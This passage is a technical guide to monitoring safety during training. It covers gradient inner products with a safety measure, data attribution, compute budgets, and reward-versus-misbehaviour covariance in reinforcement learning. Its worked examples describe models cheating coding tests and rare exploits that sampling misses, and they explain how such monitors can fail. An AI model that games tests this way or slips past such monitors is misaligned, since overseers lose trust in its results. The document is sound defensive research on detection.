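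Gradient clipping limits the length of g, usually by scaling down the whole vector when it is too long. This shrinks a plain step without changing its sign. With momentum, clipping also changes a batch's weight relative to earlier ones, which can change the sign of the combined update. The monitor should therefore use the clipped gradient.

LoRA fine-tuning freezes a weight matrix W and trains two small matrices, A and B. The model then uses W + (α/r)BA, where r is the number of columns in B and α is a constant. The monitor must differentiate s with respect to A and B rather than W, because training does not change W.

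B usually starts at zero, which makes the gradient of A zero at first, so the first step changes only B. If G_s and G_L are the gradients of s and L with respect to the full matrix, the inner product for B is

(α/r)² ⟨G_sAᵀ, G_LAᵀ⟩

The brackets denote the sum of entry-by-entry products. The matrix A passes only r directions of the layer's input, so two gradients that conflict in the full matrix can agree in the part that LoRA can change.

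Developers can handle all of these corrections at once by saving the weights, letting the optimiser take its step, and subtracting the old weights from the new ones to get Δw. They then multiply Δw by the ∇s computed at the old weights. To get the reading before they update the model, they can run the step on a copy of the weights and of the optimiser's running averages.

### Measuring one update directly

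The simplest alternative is to compute s before and after a real update and subtract. This requires no safety gradient, and the difference includes the effects of curvature and every feature of the optimiser. However, it is available only after the update and can't be broken down by layer.

Rounding can also hide the change. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, adjacent values near −20 are 0.125 apart, so a log-probability stored in this format can't represent a fall of 0.007. Both evaluations should therefore use the same anchors and, as far as possible, 32-bit arithmetic.

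*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) tested the first-order formula on GPT-2, a small language model, by comparing predicted with actual changes in validation loss after a plain gradient step on random subsets of training batches. With outliers removed, the typical error was below 5% of the actual change at a learning rate of 0.001 and below 10% at 0.0001. Adding the curvature term reduced these limits to 2% and 4%. The limits were higher at the smaller learning rate, where errors should in theory be smaller, because the actual changes were so small that numerical errors made up more of them. The test used a validation loss, and a safety measure with sharper curvature could give larger errors.

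A Jacobian-vector product avoids subtracting two nearly equal numbers. As the model processes the anchors, the software also tracks how fast each activation would change if the weights moved along Δw. The rate of change at the output is ∇s·Δw, computed without building ∇s. *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel* (Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz, 2022) describes this operation as pushing a direction in weight space forward to a direction in output space. Ordinary backpropagation is the reverse operation, the vector-Jacobian product, which carries a direction in output space back to weight space.

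One forward product gives a separate predicted change for each anchor, so it can show that training is weakening refusals about malware but not about weapons. One backward pass instead gives a separate value for each layer.

Where the software doesn't support forward products, developers can approximate one by evaluating the model at two nearby points:

∇s·Δw ≈ [s(w + hΔw) − s(w − hΔw)] / 2h

The second-order terms cancel because the two points lie on opposite sides of w. A larger h makes the difference easier to distinguish from rounding error but increases the remaining curvature error.

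### Tracing a reading to training examples

For a plain gradient step, a reading is the average of one inner product per training example, but computing a full gradient for every example would be slow. Wang and colleagues compute all these inner products in a single backward pass, using a method they call the ghost dot-product.

"Data Shapley in One Training Run" divides credit for a model's performance among its training examples using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. To first order, an example's Shapley value for one plain gradient step is −η times the inner product of its gradient with the validation gradient.

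The method relies on the structure of a linear layer. If an example enters the layer as a list of numbers a, and b is the gradient of its loss with respect to the layer's output, then the gradient of the weight matrix contains every product of an entry of a with an entry of b. For two examples, the inner product of these matrices is

⟨a₁ ⊗ b₁, a₂ ⊗ b₂⟩ = (a₁·a₂)(b₁·b₂)

where ⊗ denotes the table of products. Suppose a training example has a = (1, 2) and b = (0.5, −1), and an anchor has a = (2, 1) and b = (1, 1). The two short inner products are 4 and −0.5, so the result is −2. Building both 2 × 2 gradient matrices and multiplying them entry by entry also gives −2. Backpropagation has already computed every a and b, so the ghost method never builds the matrices.

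For text, each layer has one a and one b per token, and the formula sums the products over every pair of tokens, one from each example. With long texts and narrow layers, there are so many pairs that building the gradients takes less memory than storing the products.

Wang and colleagues add the validation example's loss to the training loss, so that one backward pass handles both. A safety monitor can do the same with its anchors, but the training code must then rebuild the weight gradient from the stored a and b of the training examples alone, so that the anchors don't affect the update. If the anchor loss is −s, a positive inner product means the training example raises s.

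The resulting values can identify useful and harmful data. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on part of the Pile, a large text collection, and found that about 16% of the training texts had negative total values. A second model trained without these texts needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss. This supports using the method to find data that work against a chosen measure, although the measure here was general language performance rather than safety.

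Those experiments trained with AdamW but scored examples as if training had used plain gradient steps. Ding and colleagues extended the ghost method to Adam. Because Adam divides by √v, the effects of separate examples don't simply add up, so they replace the division with a linear approximation around the previous value of v. The approximate scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the exact ones.

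A simpler approximation holds v fixed at its previous value. A training gradient gᵢ then contributes in proportion to ∇s·[gᵢ / (√v + ε)], which equals [∇s / (√v + ε)]·gᵢ. The monitor can therefore rescale the safety gradient once and take its ordinary inner product with each example's gradient. The momentum part of the update comes from earlier batches, so the monitor needs to log it separately.

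Inner products between examples can also show how training on one of a model's answers affects the probability of its other answers. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, used reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks such as shopping on a simulated website. For each attempt in a group, they computed the average inner product between the gradient of its log-probability and the corresponding gradients for the group. Low-reward attempts had much larger values just before an episode of instability than just after it. To first order, a large value means that making a bad attempt less likely also makes the others less likely, including the correct ones. The published comparison covers only the period around one episode, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not test how well these values predict instability.

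### Using blocks of the neural tangent kernel

The empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) gives the same breakdown at the level of the model's outputs. The full kernel is far too large to compute for a language model. Lin calculates that storing the derivatives used to build it would take 40,000 gigabytes for 1,000 inputs, 100 outputs and 100 million weights. But a monitor needs only the product of the loss derivatives and the block of the kernel that links anchors to training examples.

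Novak and colleagues show how to multiply the kernel by a list of numbers without building it. If J_anchor and J_train are the tables of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, then

K(anchor, train) u = J_anchor(J_trainᵀ u)

If u contains the derivatives of the training loss with respect to the model's outputs, the part in brackets is the ordinary training gradient. Applying J_anchor to it takes one Jacobian-vector product on the anchors and gives the rate at which training is changing each anchor output, up to sign and the learning rate. For a plain gradient step, the kernel calculation is therefore the same computation as the Jacobian-vector product.

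Developers who want a separate value for each pair of anchor and training example can reduce each anchor to one number sⱼ and each training example to its loss Lᵢ. The ghost method can then compute the table of values −∇sⱼ·∇Lᵢ, which has one row per anchor, one column per training example, and no dimension for the vocabulary. For developers who need the kernel entries themselves, Novak and colleagues offer structured derivatives, a method that exploits the highly repetitive derivatives of many layers. In the derivative of a matrix multiplication, for instance, the same input list appears in every row, so one copy is enough.

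Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022) shrink the kernel by approximating it in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*. They add up the network's O outputs, divide by √O, and compute the kernel of that single number. They use this kernel for every output and assume that different outputs don't affect one another. For randomly initialised networks of width n, they prove that the relative error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

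The approximation based on the sum of a network's outputs is not guaranteed to hold after training. In experiments on image classifiers, the effects between different outputs were far from negligible, although the approximation's predictions moved closer to those of the full kernel during training. Refusals call for particular caution because they depend on differences between a language model's output scores. The model converts these scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which ignores any amount added equally to all of them, but the sum of the scores tracks exactly this shared change. The approximation therefore works for refusals only if the differences respond to training in the same way as the sum, and training can break that similarity.

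*On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* (2026) mentions another shortcut, which keeps only the first output. In a language model, that output would be the score of one arbitrary token. Neither shortcut is a good basis for a safety measurement when exact products are available.

### Compressing gradients by random projection

The basic procedure needs only two gradients at a time, both already in memory, so it doesn't need compression. Compression helps when developers want to keep the gradients of thousands of batches or examples and compare them later with a safety measure they haven't yet chosen. They also need to save the model's weights, because the new safety gradient must come from the same point in training as the saved gradients.

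A random projection replaces a gradient with a much shorter list of d numbers, each a random mixture of all the original entries. Applying the same projection to both gradients preserves their inner product on average, after rescaling, with a typical error of about 1/√d times the product of their norms. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses d = 8,192 to select training data for a particular skill, which implies an error of about 0.011 in the cosine. This is small enough for finding the most similar examples among many. But a true cosine of −0.005 could easily come out positive, and a safety monitor may need to detect conflicts that small.

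Xia and colleagues average the gradient over the tokens of each response, which tends to give short responses larger gradients. Their selection favoured short examples when they used plain inner products, so they use the cosine with Adam's update, which compares only directions. A monitor should keep the gradient magnitudes, because a short response with a large gradient does move the weights further.

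Projecting a full gradient takes a lot of computation. TRAK, an earlier method for tracing model behaviour to training data, uses specialised code to avoid storing the enormous projection matrix. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) introduces LoGra, which projects the two factors of a layer's gradient, a and b, before combining them. LoGra adds a small bypass to each layer, with an inner matrix that starts at zero so that the model's output doesn't change. The gradient of that inner matrix is the projected gradient.

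LoGra can use a random projection or one that keeps the directions in which the activations and their gradients vary most. The random projection suits monitoring better, because the other systematically discards directions that may matter for safety. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compresses further and uses only the last four blocks of the model, which is enough for ranking examples but doesn't give the total effect of an update.

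Developers can test a projection by comparing it with a larger one. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) does this on GPT-2, checking whether 256, 1,024 or 2,304 dimensions per layer rank training examples in the same order as 4,096. For a monitor, it would be better to compute the exact inner product at a few steps and count how often the projected value has the wrong sign, because a ranking can be nearly perfect even if every value is slightly too high.

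### Sampling nearby weights

Developers can also estimate the gradient covariance without computing a safety gradient. They add random noise with variance σ² to the weights of many copies of the model, measure the covariance of s and −L across the copies, and divide it by σ². This is inefficient when the conflict is weak. With N independent copies, the standard error of the correlation is about 1/√N, so distinguishing a cosine of 0.01 from zero by two standard errors would take about 40,000 copies. The basic procedure needs only one extra backward pass to get the same quantity.

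Kreer and colleagues instead sample with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step moves the weights slightly to reduce the loss on a random batch, pulls them back towards the original model and adds random noise. They run several independent chains and compute the covariance over all the recorded values. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reverses the sign of the covariance with an example's loss, so that a positive value means giving the example more weight would raise the measured quantity. A susceptibility is a closely related covariance that researchers use to study a network's internal structure. As *Patterning* (2026) explains, it measures how a small shift in the training data would change a chosen property, and the samples can all come from the original data. Developers can therefore estimate the effects of many possible data changes without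 retraining.

The sampling method affects the result. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) compares the usual susceptibilities with a version based on equal Gaussian noise in every direction. It calls the Gaussian version "in many ways inferior", mainly because its readings barely distinguished 32 parts of the network from one another. This is a drawback for studying a network's structure, but not for predicting a plain gradient step.

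*Structural Inference* (2025), which measured susceptibilities in a transformer with 3 million weights, identifies two further problems. Researchers have a poor understanding of how the sampler's settings affect the results, and successive samples resemble one another, so they contain less information than the same number of independent samples. One advantage of sampling for safety is that the measured quantity need not be differentiable. It could be the actual refusal rate, provided the noise is large enough to change some replies.

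### Averaging out batch noise

Single-batch readings can switch sign from batch to batch even when their average, which determines the trend, is slightly negative. If readings have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the true mean is −0.005, you can learn almost nothing about the trend from a single reading. The standard error of an average over n independent readings is 0.05/√n, so it takes 400 readings to place the mean two standard errors below zero. A larger batch reduces the noise in each reading. A moving average over many steps also reduces noise, but it responds more slowly when the trend changes.

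Developers should average the inner products rather than the cosines. Batch noise makes the training gradient longer without changing its average direction. If the noise is ten times as long as the true gradient, a true cosine of 0.2 will appear as about 0.02 in a typical batch. The inner product doesn't have this bias, as long as the anchors don't also appear in the training batch.

Because of momentum, consecutive Adam updates share most of their past gradients, so readings based on these updates are positively correlated. Treating the readings as independent understates the uncertainty of their average. One solution is to average them in blocks much longer than momentum's averaging window, which is about ten steps for β₁ = 0.9, and estimate the uncertainty from the variation between block averages.

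### The bookkeeping check

The predicted changes in s, added up over a run, should match the measured change:

Σₜ ∇s(wₜ)·Δwₜ ≈ s(w_end) − s(w_start)

Wang and colleagues build the same accounting into their training-data values, which add up to the total change in validation loss, apart from Taylor approximation error. A monitor needs only the logged predictions and two evaluations of s to run this check. If the predictions add up to −0.70 and s fell by 0.73, the estimator is working, but if s fell by 2, the estimator missed most of the decline.

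To find the cause, developers can return to a saved checkpoint, take a single step, and compare the predicted and measured changes. They can then repeat the step from the same checkpoint with half the learning rate, since a Taylor expansion predicts how each kind of error should shrink.

| What happens to the mismatch | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| It halves when the learning rate halves | The monitor uses the wrong update or gradient, for example by omitting momentum or weight decay, or by including frozen weights |
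| It falls to about a quarter | Curvature: the step is too large for a first-order prediction |
| It varies irregularly and doesn't shrink | Rounding errors, or dropout left on |
| Single steps match but the total doesn't | The monitor skipped too many steps, someone changed the anchors, or small curvature errors accumulated in one direction |

If the monitor runs only every k steps, developers can still accurately estimate the change in the safety property between readings by saving the weights at each one. They take the dot product of the total weight change between two readings and the average of the safety gradients at those readings. This trapezoidal rule removes the leading curvature error, but it can be applied only after the second reading and can miss sharp changes in between.

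A monitor that never recalculates ∇s can badly mispredict changes in safety. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 ordinary instructions and tracked how far the weights moved along a fixed "danger" direction, obtained by training a model on harmful data. In the first stage, the movement along this direction grew from 0 to about 6, while a safety score fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1.0. Multiplying the distance by a constant slope would have wrongly predicted that most of the damage would occur in the first stage. If s follows the safety score, a monitor that recomputes ∇s can detect the steeper slope as the model reaches it.

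Agreement between the predicted and measured changes in s validates the estimator but not the choice of s. If s stays level while the model starts answering harmful requests, s is the wrong measure of safety, even if the predictions were accurate.

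## Compute and memory costs

A monitor that logs one total per reading needs one extra backward pass each time, which adds less than 1% to the compute used by many training runs. Logging a separate value for every training example takes more compute, and logging one for every possible output token is infeasible for a modern language model.

### A worked compute budget

A forward pass takes about 2 arithmetic operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about 4, because it computes derivatives with respect to both the activations and the weights. Training a model with N weights therefore takes about 6N operations per token. *R&B* (2025), which compares methods for choosing the mix of training data, uses this count for every gradient and adds a cost proportional to N for each inner product.

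If the anchor set has A tokens, each training batch has D tokens and the monitor takes a reading every k steps, then

overhead = 6NA / (k × 6ND) = A / (kD)

A set of 200 anchors with 200 tokens each contains 40,000 tokens. With batches of 500,000 tokens and a reading every 10 steps, the overhead is 40,000 / 5,000,000, or 0.8%. For a model with 8 billion weights, the anchor pass takes about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ operations, and the inner product adds a negligible 16 billion.

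| Anchor tokens | Tokens per training batch | Steps between readings | Added compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 500,000 | 10 | 0.8% |
| 40,000 | 500,000 | 1 | 8% |
| 40,000 | 16,000 | 10 | 25% |
| 1,600,000 | 500,000 | 10 | 32% |
| 1,600,000 | 500,000 | 400 | 0.8% |

The third row is a small fine-tuning run with 16 texts of 1,000 tokens per batch. Here the same anchor set adds a large overhead, and developers would need to use fewer anchors or take readings less often. The last two rows use 50 transcripts of an AI agent at work, each 32,000 tokens long.

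A forward pass alone takes a third as much compute as a gradient, so logging s without its gradient would add under 0.3% in the first case. A Jacobian-vector product takes about as much compute as a gradient because each layer performs two extra matrix multiplications, but it doesn't require storing activations for a backward pass.

### Memory for gradients

The safety gradient of an 8-billion-weight model takes 16 GB in 16-bit precision. Training such a model with Adam commonly takes about 128 GB before activations, so storing the safety gradient adds about an eighth. *Dynamic Gradient Alignment for Online Data Mixing* (2024), which presents a method for choosing training data by comparing gradients, puts the increase at between 0 and 25%. The upper figure applies when activations take little memory and the weights, gradients and optimizer states all use the same number format.

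Developers can avoid most of this memory use. Backpropagation produces ∇s one layer at a time, so the monitor can multiply each layer's part by the stored training gradient and then discard it. The part for a 4,096 by 14,336 weight matrix takes up about 120 MB.

Keeping the whole safety gradient ∇s in memory lets the monitor take its inner product with every update until the next anchor pass, at almost no extra compute. When k = 10, this gives ten times as many readings to average over, which helps reduce batch noise, but the readings become less accurate as the stored gradient goes out of date.

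Gradients for individual training examples are much harder to store. A hundred of them take up 1.6 TB for the same model. Projecting each one to 4,096 numbers reduces the total to under 2 MB, but each gradient still has to be computed first.

### Why the full kernel is out of reach

The full eNTK needs the derivative of every output score with respect to every weight. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, one position in one text requires 128,000 gradients, which take up about 2 million GB. The kernel entry for a pair of positions is a 128,000 by 128,000 table, which takes up 33 GB. Computing it by direct multiplication would take about 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly the number in 11,000 training steps of 500,000 tokens each.

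The algorithms of Novak and colleagues reduce the computation but not the size of the finished kernel table. Linking 100 anchors to 100 training examples, at one position each, would still produce about 330 TB of kernel entries. *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* (2026) calls the memory for a kernel covering all output classes "prohibitive at scale".

Mohamadi and colleagues calculate that replacing the outputs with a single number reduces time and memory by a factor equal to the square of the number of outputs, or about 16 billion for this vocabulary. *Training-Free Neural Active Learning with Initialization-Robustness Guarantees* (2023) gets a similar reduction by keeping one randomly chosen output.

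If the scalar is a random output or the sum of all outputs, it can miss the differences between token scores that refusals depend on. Using the safety measure and the training loss as the scalars keeps the gradient covariance exact, but developers have to choose the safety measure in advance and compute new gradients if they later think of a better one.

### What it costs to trace readings to training examples

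The ghost dot-product, which finds each example's contribution without building its gradient, adds little compute or memory on small models. Ding and colleagues timed their version for Adam on GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights, using one A100 GPU. Training slowed from 92.4 to 87.9 examples per second, about 5%, and peak memory rose by less than 1 MB. Computing a separate gradient and Adam update for every example cut the speed to 25.6 examples per second and raised peak memory by 150%.

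Wang and colleagues found that their original version for plain gradient steps ran almost as fast as ordinary training. Adding the curvature term made training about twice as slow. A large anchor set would add more overhead than these results suggest, because the anchors join the training batch. Adding 40,000 anchor tokens to every batch of 500,000 increases compute by 8%. If the combined batch doesn't fit in memory, the training code has to split it into smaller ones, which can require more backward passes.

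Storing the gradients for later searches is more demanding. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) approximates each layer's projected gradient, a small matrix, as the product of two vectors and stores only the vectors (a rank-1 approximation). On OLMo-3-7B, this reduced storage for 2.2 million examples from 1,639 to 81 GiB. It also cut the time to search for the examples that influenced 1,000 responses from 782 to 36 seconds.

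With the rank-1 step, the retrieved examples were slightly less useful. One training step on them raised the probability of the target response by an average of 0.50 percentage points, compared with 0.55 without the rank-1 step. Using some of the saved space for a larger projection raised the increase to 0.99 points, with 647 GiB of storage.

At the same projection size, the gradient pass took about 68 hours on one H200 GPU with or without the rank-1 compression step. LoRIF took between 186 and 200 hours on two H200s to build the whole index for a 70-billion-weight model and 3.8 million examples. By the 6N rule, a gradient pass over a full dataset takes about as much compute as training on it once, so repeating the pass at many checkpoints would take more compute than the training run.

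### How SimpleLoRIF reduces the price

Reddy and colleagues designed SimpleLoRIF (October 2026) to search large fine-tuning datasets for examples that might weaken safety. It uses the same two-sided random projection as LoGra, which reduces each layer's gradient to a 32 by 32 matrix, or 1,024 numbers. It then stores that matrix in rank-1 form as two vectors, u and v, with 64 numbers in total. The inner product of two examples' stored gradients for a layer is (u₁·u₂)(v₁·v₂), the same form as in the ghost dot-product.

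SimpleLoRIF also drops LoRIF's curvature correction. That suits a monitor, since the first-order effect of the next step doesn't depend on curvature.

The backward pass accounts for most of the remaining computation, so SimpleLoRIF computes gradients only for the last four transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up a language model. The forward pass still runs through the whole network, but the backward pass stops after those four blocks. Reddy and colleagues report a 91.5% speed-up over the same method applied to all blocks. This probably means it ran about 1.9 times as fast, not that it took 91.5% less time, because the forward pass accounts for a third of the operations. Even removing the backward pass entirely would make the calculation only three times as fast, apart from any gain from larger batches.

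SimpleLoRIF processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in 1 hour 1 minute on eight H100 GPUs, using gradients from a model with only 0.6 billion weights. That is about 115,000 examples per GPU-hour, compared with 32,000 for LoRIF on a model 12 times as large. The text lengths and GPUs also differed, but much of the speed clearly came from using a small model. A monitor can't substitute a smaller model, because it needs the gradients of the model being trained.

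Reddy and colleagues chose four blocks after a test on mathematics problems. They scored each test problem by the cosine between its gradient and the most similar training gradient, then used AUC to measure how well the scores identified problems that the model had newly learned to solve. AUC here is the probability that a newly solved problem scores higher than one that was not newly solved, so 0.5 is chance. Four blocks gave 0.684 and two gave about 0.65, while six or eight added little. Changing the size of the projection had little effect on speed or AUC, and a smaller model lowered the AUC too much.

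This doesn't validate SimpleLoRIF for safety monitoring. An AUC of 0.684 is modest even for ranking mathematics problems, and the test discarded gradient lengths and didn't check whether the inner products had the right sign. If the last four blocks contribute +0.03 to the gradient covariance and the earlier ones contribute −0.05, a monitor limited to the last four would show safety rising when it is falling. Rank-1 storage adds further error, as it kept only 31% to 39% of the squared size of the projected gradients in the 7-billion-weight model that Li and colleagues tested. SimpleLoRIF is therefore better suited to finding suspicious examples after an alarm than to triggering the alarm.

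### Larger models, longer texts and more measures

The percentage compute overhead doesn't depend on model size N, because N cancels in the formula. Memory use does grow with model size. A 16-bit gradient for a model with 70 billion weights takes 140 GB. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their weights, so compute depends on the number of weights each token uses, but the gradient still has an entry for every weight.

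Developers usually split large models across many GPUs, which is called sharded training. Each GPU can compute the inner product of its own slices of the two gradients, and the GPUs then add up their results, exchanging only one number per layer. The 16 GB safety gradient takes up 0.25 GB per GPU when split across 64 GPUs.

The anchor pass takes extra time because the GPUs have to fetch one another's weights again. With 40,000 tokens spread over 512 GPUs, each GPU has fewer than 80 to process. If fetching the weights takes as long as the arithmetic in an ordinary step, the anchor pass will last almost as long as that step. Taking a reading every 10 steps would then add nearly 10% to the running time, rather than 0.8%.

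Existing software covers part of the work. *Bergson* (2026), an open-source library for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, supports Adam's rescaling and models sharded across several machines, but it doesn't track experts in recent mixture-of-experts models that store them together in one block. *dattri-LLM* (2026) compares the speed of four such libraries but leaves out embeddings and the output layer. These omissions may be acceptable for ranking training examples but would make a monitor's total incomplete.

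The compute needed for attention, the operation that lets each token draw on earlier ones, grows with the square of the text's length, which the 6N rule leaves out. In an 8-billion-weight model with 32 layers of width 4,096, attention adds about half to the compute per token at 32,000 tokens. Long texts can also eliminate the ghost dot-product's memory savings. For texts of T tokens and a weight matrix of d₁ by d₂, Wang and colleagues show that it saves memory only if 2T² < d₁d₂. For a 4,096 by 14,336 matrix, the savings end at about 5,400 tokens.

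Tracking more safety measures need not add much compute if the total number of anchor tokens stays fixed. In the first case in the table, 20 measures with 40,000 anchor tokens each would add 16%, while dividing 40,000 tokens among all 20 would add about 0.8%. Twenty small backward passes run less efficiently than one large one, but a single Jacobian-vector product avoids this problem because it returns a separate value for every anchor.

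*DynamixSFT* (2025) takes similar periodic measurements to adjust the mix of fine-tuning data during training. It tests 19 datasets every 50 steps using only forward passes, which adds about 12.7% to training compute by the paper's estimate (19/50 × 1/3). Earlier methods, which needed gradients for every dataset or repeated forward passes, added between 139% and 760%.

### The price of behavioural evaluations

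The usual alternative is to test the model's behaviour at each checkpoint. If a test has 400 harmful prompts and the replies average 500 tokens, generating them takes about 400,000N operations for a model with N parameters, at 2N per token. A covariance reading on 40,000 anchor tokens takes 240,000N. In practice generation is slower, because the model writes one token at a time and reads its weights from memory for each one. A judge model must then read the replies, which takes more compute.

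Published budgets show that evaluation can use a large share of a project's compute. In *Rethinking Local Learning* (2026), 72 fine-tuning runs took about 1,440 GPU-hours, and testing the finished models on seven general benchmarks took about 288. That is about 20 GPU-hours to train each model and 4 to test it, so testing ten checkpoints per run would have taken twice as many GPU-hours as the training. The share is smaller in larger projects. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) found from the computing records of Moshi, a speech model, that periodic validation took 2.8% of the total compute and evaluation took 7.2%. About a quarter of the evaluation compute was used to generate samples for people to assess.

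Developers can run tests alongside training, but the two may compete for the same hardware. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) trained several copies of a model at once and ran evaluation on the same GPUs, which slowed training. When training got ahead, the evaluation process skipped checkpoints, so the gap between tests depended on how fast the tests ran. Computing the covariance inside the training loop keeps measurements on schedule, but training has to wait for each one.

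## Estimating the covariance from sampled outputs in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If developers also score each answer for safety, the covariance between the two sets of scores predicts whether the next update will make safe answers more or less common. Computing this output covariance doesn't require a safety gradient or a differentiable safety score, so the score can be a judge model's yes-or-no verdict.

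### Deriving the identity

Consider one prompt, and suppose that each possible answer y has its own adjustable logit z(y). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(y) = e^(z(y)) / (sum of e^z over all answers)

These probabilities are the model's policy. The advantage A(y) is the reward R(y) minus the model's average reward on the prompt. It is positive for better-than-average answers, and its own average is zero. When the logits change, the probabilities change at the rate

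dp(y)/dt = p(y) × [dz(y)/dt − average of dz/dt]

The average appears because raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Plain gradient ascent on the expected reward raises each logit at the rate p(y)A(y), so training is slow to change rare answers. The natural policy gradient removes the factor p(y). It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly small parameter changes alter the model's output probabilities. As *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows, each logit then rises in proportion to its advantage, which gives

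dp(y)/dt = p(y)A(y)

Biologists call this the replicator equation: types that do better than average spread. Now let m(y) be any score attached to an answer, and let S be its expected value, the sum of p(y)m(y). Multiplying the replicator equation by m(y) and summing over answers gives

dS/dt = Σ p(y)A(y)m(y) = Cov(A, m) = Cov(R, m)

The sum is a covariance because the advantages average zero, and subtracting the average reward doesn't affect a covariance.

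This is the selection term of Price's equation. The transmission term is zero because an update changes how often the model writes a particular answer, but not whether that answer is honest. *The Price equation program* (2018) notes that this term is zero when individuals keep their type.

Plain gradient steps can shift the balance between honest and dishonest answers even when the two earn equal rewards and the output covariance is zero. When two answers share the top reward and some others score lower, plain gradient steps increase the ratio of the more common answer's probability to the other's. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a mixture of fixed behaviours. The natural gradient keeps the ratio constant for any two answers with the same reward.

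### A worked example

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a coding task. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if its code passes the tests, and a judge flags answers that cheat, for example by detecting the tests and returning the expected results.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
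| Misbehaviour flag | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average reward is 0.5. Multiplying each advantage by its flag gives 0.5 for each of the first three answers, −0.5 for the fifth and zero for the rest. These sum to 1.0, and dividing by the eight answers gives a covariance of 0.125, so training reinforces the misbehaviour. With a step size of 0.1, the share of cheating answers would rise from 50% to about 51.25%. A safety score that gives 1 to honest answers would have a covariance of −0.125.

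The covariance across the eight answers themselves is exactly 0.125. To estimate the covariance over all the answers the model could have written, developers should divide by seven instead of eight, which gives 0.143. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that this estimate is unbiased.

When both scores are yes-or-no, the covariance has a simple form. If a fraction q of the answers earn the reward, then

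Cov(R, m) = q(1 − q) × (misbehaviour rate among rewarded answers − rate among unrewarded answers)

In the example this is 0.25 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.125. If the model later passes the tests 95% of the time and the gap between the two rates stays at 0.5, the covariance falls to about 0.024. It is zero when every answer passes or every answer fails, because training then doesn't reinforce any answer over another.

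Many developers use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the covariance doubles to 0.25. The divisor differs between prompts, which changes how much each prompt counts. A monitor should therefore use the same advantages as the training code and include any penalty for moving away from the original model.

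Eight answers are weak evidence. If four of them earn rewards and four misbehave at random, the covariance will be 0.125 or more 24% of the time. Training runs collect far larger samples. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each of 512 prompts per round in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. If half of the answers were rewarded, half misbehaved and the two were unrelated, the average covariance over 512 prompts would have a standard error of about 0.004. A true covariance of 0.01 would be detectable in a single round if the judge's flags were reliable.

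### Why each prompt needs its own covariance

Advantages are relative to other answers to the same prompt. Training can make one answer to a prompt more likely only by making other answers to that prompt less likely, so the identity does not include differences between prompts.

Suppose a model samples eight answers to each of two prompts. On the easy prompt, six answers are rewarded and two contain misbehaviour, and both of those two are rewarded. On the hard prompt, two answers are rewarded and six contain misbehaviour, including both rewarded ones. The covariance between misbehaviour and reward is +0.0625 for each prompt, so training favours misbehaviour on both.

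Pooling the 16 answers gives a covariance of exactly zero. The pooled figure equals the average covariance within prompts plus the covariance of the per-prompt averages. The second term is −0.0625 here, because the model misbehaves more on the hard prompt, where it gets less reward. A monitor should calculate the covariance within each prompt and then average the results.

### Samples from a slightly different model

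Training systems often generate answers with an out-of-date copy of the model, or with separate software that produces slightly different probabilities. An unweighted covariance then describes the model that generated the answers rather than the one being trained. The usual correction is importance sampling, which weights each answer by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it.

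For a whole answer, this weight is the product of one ratio per token. If every ratio is 1.01, an answer of 1,000 tokens gets a weight of about 21,000. Han and Hu warn that the weights on long agent transcripts can span several orders of magnitude, so a few samples can dominate the average. Developers therefore cap or clip the ratios, which reduces the noise but introduces a bias. Adding the same constant to every reward then changes the expected update, although it doesn't change which answers are better. Han and Hu remove this problem by estimating a covariance between the reward and the weighted gradient, which stays the same when a constant is added to every reward. A safety monitor should also subtract weighted averages, so that raising every reward by the same amount doesn't look like selection for or against safety.

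### Behaviour that the samples never contain

If no sampled answer misbehaves, every flag is zero and so is the estimated covariance. Suppose a model exploits a flaw in its tests once in 10,000 answers. The exploit always earns the reward, and other answers earn it half the time. At first, a round of 4,096 answers has only about a one-in-three chance of containing the exploit. Under the natural gradient with a step size of 0.1, the exploit's odds would still grow by 5% per update on average. If the average reward stayed at one half, the exploit would reach 1% of answers after about 90 updates.

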